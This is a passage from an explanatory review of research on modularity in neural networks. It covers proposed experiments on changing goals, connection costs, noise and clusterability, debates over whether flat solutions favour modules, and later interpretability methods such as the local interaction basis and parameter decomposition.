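The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to modularity. Adding a third neuron that always outputs 3 to either layer lowers it from 1.41 to 0.60. Changing the goals might have had a similar effect, because it also changed the size of the numbers the networks had to produce. x + y is never above 18, but ax + by can reach 144 when a and b are 8. The team had suggested comparing against a fixed ax + by, and using large values of a and b there would remove this difference in size.

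A weakness of the task is that changing a and b gives the network no reason to keep the digits apart in its last layers, although it may still keep them apart in earlier layers. A network that stores the digits separately has to adjust two final weights to meet each new goal. A network that stores their sum and difference can also do this by adjusting two, because ax + by equals ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y).

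A better family of goals would assign a random value to each possible left digit and each possible right digit, and require the network to output the sum of the two values. A network that processed the digits separately would have to relearn 20 values at each switch, while one that treated every pair as a separate case would have to relearn 100. A volunteer could run this experiment with little change to the original code and test for modules by disabling groups of neurons.

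### Experiment 4: making connections costly

Clune and colleagues produced modules without changing the goal. They evolved networks on "L and R" for 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population and 50 runs per condition. In one condition, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though this factor counted only a quarter of the time.

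| Median result, or share of runs | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Separate neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues took networks that had mastered one goal and switched them to the other. The modular networks adapted roughly twenty times faster, although selection had never rewarded adaptability. This result made the team reconsider MVG, because it suggested that modules help with a new goal even if something else has to produce them first.

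The rows about inputs and separate neurons matter more than the Q-score, which Béna and Goodman found to be a poor guide to specialisation. For those rows, Clune and colleagues checked directly whether the modules matched the two halves of the task, and in nearly half of the runs they didn't. The penalty on connections also raised Q on a task with no natural halves, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were black, though by less than on the retina task. So the penalty produces some modularity by itself, and volunteers should include a task like this one to find out how much.

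Clune and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce modules, and neither did adding a meaningless second objective to selection. Shuffling the input positions left Q at 0.35, so the modules didn't depend on the left pixels starting out next to each other. Combining the connection cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

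Experiment 4 would take this to larger networks trained by gradient descent, and compare a penalty on all connections with one that grows with distance. The default penalty in the 2013 paper was on the length of connections, not their number as the team described it. Clune and colleagues also tried penalizing the number and got similar results, so the choice between the two didn't matter much in their tiny networks.

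The team had a biological reason to expect that distance might matter more. Connections are clearly expensive in a brain, but it is harder to see what they cost when bacteria send signals with molecules. Nearly everything in an organism, on the other hand, interacts mostly with what is close to it. A programmer can imitate this by giving each neuron a position and adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

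Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every distance is 1, this becomes an ordinary penalty on total connection strength, so the team's comparison needs only one change to the code.

Two neurons that ought to work together may start far apart, and gradient descent can weaken the connection between them but can't move them closer. Clune and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the position for each internal neuron that would keep its connections shortest. Brain-inspired modular training, a method from 2023, adds a distance penalty to gradient descent and also swaps neurons to shorten their connections. This partly answers the team's question about positioning, since the starting layout matters less if neurons can move. Searching for good swaps is slow, so the method does it only periodically during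 training.

### Experiment 5: one subtask after another

In the retina and digit tasks, the network can solve the two subtasks in parallel. Experiment 5 would make the second subtask depend on the first. For example, the left half of the retina might determine which pattern the network should look for on the right. The team wanted to know whether such tasks produce more or less modularity, whether they are harder to learn, and whether it matters which subtask changes. It may well matter under gradient descent, because corrections to the first module pass back through the second. If the second subtask changes, its module will be wrong for a while and may pass misleading corrections back to the first module, even though that module was working well.

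### Experiment 8: noise

An organism receives far more information than it can use, so it has to discard most of it. Neural networks, by contrast, often have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly, including its random errors. The team guessed that networks might become sparser, and so more modular, if they could not fit this noise. Experiment 8 would add fresh random noise to the digit images and their labels every time the network trained on them. The retina task is a poor choice here because its pixels are only on or off.

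Another reader suggested putting noise inside the network, which would act like a connection cost because each extra input to a neuron would bring in more noise. But noise can also favour extra connections. If a neuron adds up n inputs that carry the same signal with independent noise, the signal grows by a factor of n but the noise by only √n, so more inputs improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The best existing evidence supports the reader's suggestion, since dropout, a form of internal noise, made Filan's image networks more modular.

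### Rewarding modularity directly

A researcher can also skip the indirect pressures and put modularity in the loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer into groups and defined clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 when no connections run between groups. With k equal groups, random weights give about 1/k. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs reached only 0.6 with two groups, compared with 0.5 for random weights, even after a search for the best grouping. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to increase C as well as to do their task. They assigned neurons to four groups arbitrarily, since more careful groupings gave no lasting benefit. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language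 models, learned a form of arithmetic perfectly, and the groups were fully separated in every part of the network they targeted.

The separated modules were no more specialised than before. On CIFAR-10, some modules became necessary for particular classes, such as trucks, but so did arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues further trained Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions. Its groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the modularity term, and the modular version performed worse.

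Modularity made the networks' circuits smaller. A circuit here is what remains after removing every connection a network doesn't need to recognise one class. On CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in modular ones. Deleting the connections between groups can't account for this, because they made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. The structure of the rest of the network must have changed too, which should make it easier for a person to study.

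Those 1,024 connections may also help explain why the modules didn't specialise. The clusterability reward separated groups within chosen layers, but the rest of the network could still mix their signals. The reward also did not encourage modules to match subtasks, which changing goals are supposed to do. Nobody seems to have combined the reward with changing goals. Training a network with both, then disabling one module at a time, would show whether changing goals make the modules specialise.

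## Testing whether modular solutions are flatter

Changing a network's goals and penalising its connections are external pressures towards modularity. The team suspected that ordinary training might also favour modules without these pressures. Gradient descent probably finds flat solutions, which the team also called broad, more easily, and some researchers expect them to perform better on new data. If modular solutions are broader than non-modular ones, training should find them more often than would be expected from their number alone.

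The team said some of its theories predicted that modular solutions would be flatter, but it didn't state those theories in its list of experiments. Its other writing suggests one possible reason. Each module in a modular network can ignore information that only the other modules need, and Vivek Hebbar (2022) argued in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that throwing information away tends to make solutions flatter. The team also associated throwing information away with sparse and modular networks when it proposed the noise experiment.

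### Experiment 2: comparing the rise in loss

A volunteer would train image networks to zero loss on one task, perhaps using random goals or connection costs to make some solutions more modular than others. They would then vary the parameters slightly and see how quickly the loss rose. The team also wanted to know whether some tasks or network sizes generally give flatter solutions.

The team had already tested this with simple networks on the retina task, and said its intuition "seems to hold up". It gave no numbers, and none seem to be public. It also didn't say how it obtained the modular networks or scored their modularity, so this result is weak evidence.

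Two networks that compute the same function can differ in measured flatness, a problem the list didn't mention. Suppose a network multiplies its input x first by b and then by a, and the right answer is x. Any a and b with ab = 1 solve the task perfectly. With squared error summed over the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the curvature of the loss at these solutions is 4(a² + b²) in the steepest direction. That is 8 when a and b are both 1, but about 400 when a is 10 and b is 0.1.

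Many modern networks have this freedom at every neuron because they use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Before adding noise, a volunteer could rescale each neuron's incoming weight vector to length 1 and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. Otherwise a connection cost, which shrinks weights, might change the measured flatness even if it didn't make the network more modular.

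### From flat directions to features

In August 2022 the team published a calculation of what makes a solution flat. It starts with a network that outputs a single number f(x, Θ) for each input x, where Θ is the list of parameters. The total loss L is the sum of a loss l over the training examples. Training has found parameters Θ̂ with zero loss, and δ is a small change to them. Then

L(Θ̂ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

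The constant term is missing because the loss is zero, and the first-order term because Θ̂ is a minimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of curvature, and its eigenvalues say how sharply the loss curves along each of them. An eigenvalue of zero means that the loss doesn't rise along that direction, at least to second order. (The post left out the ½, which doesn't affect which directions are flat.)

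The chain rule splits each entry of the Hessian into two parts:

Hⱼₖ = Σₓ [ l″ (∂f/∂Θⱼ)(∂f/∂Θₖ) + l′ (∂²f/∂Θⱼ∂Θₖ) ]

Here l′ and l″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output. When the network gets every example exactly right, l′ is zero for each of them and the second part disappears. For squared error, l″ is 2 everywhere, which leaves

Hⱼₖ = 2 Σₓ (∂f/∂Θⱼ)(∂f/∂Θₖ)

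The team called each derivative ∂f/∂Θⱼ a feature. If f = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x), the three features are 1, x and cos(x). Each entry of the Hessian is the inner product of two features, which is their product summed over the data. The inner product measures how large the features are and how much they overlap. Two features are orthogonal if their inner product is zero.

Two small networks show how this works on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The first has two copies of the same feature, f = Θ₁x + Θ₂x. The sum of x² over the data is 2, so every entry of the Hessian is 4:

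H = [4 4; 4 4], with eigenvalues 0 and 8

The flat direction raises Θ₁ and lowers Θ₂ by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged. The second network has the features x and 1, so f = Θ₁x + Θ₂. The sum of x is 0 and the sum of 1 is 3, which gives

H = [4 0; 0 6], with eigenvalues 4 and 6

This network has no flat direction, because each parameter has an effect the other can't reproduce. The team concluded that, to second order, the number and size of a network's independent features determine how broad a solution is.

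That conclusion doesn't favour modules and may count against them. The network with two separate features has no flat direction. The team noted that features which depend on different parts of the input are likely to be independent, while features of the same part are more likely to overlap and leave flat directions. In a retina network with one module for each half, the two modules' features depend on different parts of the input. Redundancy makes a network flat in this calculation, so modular networks would have to be more redundant in some other way to be flatter.

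### Experiment 10: seeing what a network treats as redundant

Experiment 10 was to build tools for visualising flatness, starting from Hebbar's set-up. For each training example, Hebbar takes the gradient of the network's output, which lists how much the output would change with each parameter. Each example removes at most one free direction, so with N parameters and k examples, a solution usually has at least N − k free directions. It can have more if some of the gradients are combinations of others. This is more likely when an early layer gives the same output for two examples, because their gradients are then the same in every later layer.

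The team wanted to see which combinations of examples have gradients that nearly cancel out. In the network with two copies of x, the gradients for the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The gradient at 0 is zero, so no small change to the parameters can alter the output there. The gradients at −1 and 1 add up to zero, so any change that raises the output at 1 lowers it equally at −1. For the retina task, a picture of these combinations might show whether a network treats all images with the same left half alike, which a contour map of the loss would not show.

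Hebbar's count doesn't guarantee any free directions on the retina task, because eight black-or-white pixels allow 256 images and the networks of Clune and colleagues had at most 129 adjustable numbers. Any free directions would have to come from redundancy, which the tool would look for.

Hebbar also tested whether training prefers solutions with more free directions. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of free directions was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. In further tests on very small datasets, adding parameters made training less likely to find the especially flat solutions. These networks were tiny, but the results count against the assumption that training prefers flatter solutions, which was the reason for studying flatness.

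### What the critics said

Spencer Becker-Kahn, a scholar on the SERI MATS alignment training programme, objected that networks usually have several outputs. The second derivative of the loss is then a matrix, which can't come out of the sum as a single number:

H = Σₓ J(x)ᵀ M(x) J(x)

J holds the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter, and M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, M has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the team's result still holds with an extra sum over outputs. The team replied that its calculation was an example for a single output, and asked whether any loss used in practice had off-diagonal terms. Becker-Kahn then accepted that the point mattered less than it had first seemed.

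Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does have such terms. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, M has 0.09 on the diagonal and −0.09 off it. This changes how much each feature counts, but the only new flat directions come from adding the same number to every output, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cross-entropy also never reaches exactly zero, so the calculation's starting assumption never holds exactly for a classifier.

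Becker-Kahn's more important objection was that the team hadn't defined "feature". In the example with cos(x), the output is a simple weighted sum, so its derivatives are recognisable functions of the input. In a deep network, the derivatives also depend on the parameters. The team answered that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of some neurons, or of a combination of neurons. The derivatives, it said, show what each feature would look like if it were in the last layer. The team acknowledged that this was "just a suggestive hint" about how to define independent features, and planned to find them layer by layer instead.

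In September 2022 Becker-Kahn expanded the criticism into a separate post that also covered Hebbar's argument. The calculations used no facts about neural networks and would apply to almost any smooth function, so Becker-Kahn doubted that they could reveal much about deep learning. Hebbar, who was not on the modularity team, replied there, "I don't think my original post held up well". Hebbar no longer believed that the precise claim about ReLU networks applied to practical networks.

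A later post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, makes a related argument against using the Hessian to predict how well a network generalises. The Hessian combines the derivatives of the loss, which mostly measure how far the network's outputs are from the labels, with the derivatives of the outputs themselves. The output derivatives are the informative part, and researchers can study them directly.

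A reply to that post raised a more serious problem with the Hessian. Compare the losses w², w⁴ and w⁶, each with a single parameter w and a minimum at zero. Before the loss exceeds 0.0001, w can move by 0.01 in the first case, 0.1 in the second and about 0.22 in the third. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, so the Hessian can't tell them apart. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent parameter settings, uses a learning coefficient λ instead. It describes how quickly the region with loss below ε shrinks as ε does:

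volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

For these losses λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, and a lower value means a broader solution. According to the reply, the basic intuition about broad solutions holds if researchers measure breadth this way. The Hessian still gives a lower bound on λ, equal to half the number of its nonzero eigenvalues.

### Why separate modules might be flatter after all

By May 2024 Bushnaq was using the learning coefficient too. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies degeneracy, meaning changes to the parameters that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. It compares a network's outputs with its own original outputs rather than with the correct labels, so the original parameters always have zero loss and the network doesn't need to be perfectly trained.

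The project argues that, all else being equal, separate modules make a network more degenerate because they keep free directions (parameter changes that don't affect the loss) from interfering with each other. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂² and both parameters are zero. Moving either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but moving both to 0.5 raises it to 0.0625. The perfect solutions therefore form a cross rather than a whole plane, and the two parameters count as one effective parameter. If w₁ and w₂ belong to modules that don't interact, the loss can't contain a term like this. Both can then move freely at once, and the effective count falls to zero.

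This is the link between modules and flatness that the 2022 calculation lacked. In experiment 2, a volunteer who computed only Hessians would miss the difference, because the Hessian is zero at the starting point in both cases. Moving several parameters together by a definite amount would reveal it.

The argument covers only changes that keep the connections between modules fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't say how many free directions come from changing those connections, so they didn't conclude that modular networks are reliably flatter. They also acknowledged that most tasks might have far more non-modular solutions than modular ones. They didn't compare modular and non-modular networks to test any of this, so experiment 2 would still be worth running.

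The argument also led them to a new way of scoring the connections between modules. For a chosen tolerance ε, connections weaker than √ε count as absent, and stronger ones add up by their logarithms:

score = Σ log(wᵢ / √ε)

If ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. Two connections of strength 0.1 then score the same as one of strength 1, whereas adding up the weights would give them only a fifth of its score. Researchers would look for the division with the lowest total. The formula assumes that the connections impose independent constraints, and the paper offers it as a rough approximation.

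### Modules made of features

Another reason the team looked beyond weights was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't belong cleanly in either an animal module or a vehicle module. In August 2022 the team proposed building modules from features instead. It planned to test this on small networks by finding independent combinations of neurons in each layer, rewriting the weights as connections between these combinations, and checking whether each combination had a single understandable meaning.

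Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a more elaborate version. The method starts at the output and works backwards through the layers:

1. It records each layer's activations over the data and finds their principal components, the independent directions along which they vary. It drops directions that hardly vary and rescales the rest to vary equally.
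2. It measures how each remaining direction affects the features of the next layer, rotates the directions to line up with the strongest effects, and drops those that have almost none.
3. It draws a graph of how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, and searches the graph for modules.

The search in the last step uses the Q-score, which the team had criticized earlier, but applies it to the logarithms of interactions between features instead of raw weights. The main comparison was with principal component analysis (PCA) alone.

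| Network | Interactions needed, compared with PCA | Features, compared with PCA | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders, 5 networks | Fewer across the attention layer in all 5, and across the other layer in 3 | No consistent advantage | Sometimes matched the network's algorithm |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 5 networks | Fewer in every layer of all 5 | Put "animal or vehicle" in a single direction | No separate test |
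| GPT2-small, a language model | Slightly fewer in some layers | No easier to interpret | No evidence of any |

The photograph networks gave the best results. In one of them, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. To check the "animal or vehicle" direction, the researchers set it to the average value for the correct answer on each image. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests they had understood its function. However, these networks were poor classifiers, only somewhat better than a simple method that works directly on pixels.

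GPT2-small has 85 million parameters. With either method, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in its main layers before the loss rose by 0.1, an increase they considered fairly large. The first four features tracked a word's position in the text, but a random sample of the others made little sense. The researchers suspected that their central assumption was wrong for language models. The method allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, but a language model may represent many more by using only a few at a time, which is known as superposition.

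Bushnaq led the theory for this work, Avery Griffin helped with early versions of the code and analysis, and the researchers adapted Callum McDougall's software for viewing features. The first step is also close to the team's 2022 plan. The continuity with the modularity project is still an inference from people and ideas, because neither 2024 paper cites the team's posts. The two papers are explicitly linked only to each other and to older work on modularity by Kashtan and Alon, Clune and colleagues, and Filan and colleagues.

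### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

In January 2025 Bushnaq co-wrote a post titled *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Another post followed seventeen days later on attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method splits a network's parameters into components, rather than looking for meaningful directions among a layer's activations. It trains the components to be simple and uses as few of them as possible on any one input.

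Parameter decomposition is linked to flatness because changing a component can leave the output unchanged on some inputs but not on others. The earlier network with two copies of x has one flat direction over all three inputs, but at x = 0 its output is zero whatever its parameters are, so both directions are flat there. Parameter decomposition looks for this input-dependent freedom and determines which inputs each component matters for. A component plays much the same role as a module, but it can be spread over many neurons and share them with other components, which would avoid having to assign each neuron to a single module.

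Braun and colleagues describe their method as "directly inspired" by research on degeneracy in the loss landscape, and they discuss Watanabe's theory in that connection. The link to the 2022 posts is again an inference. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* followed in April 2025 and cites their paper. Its acknowledgements include Dan Braun and Daniel Filan, whose image networks had helped to prompt the modularity project.
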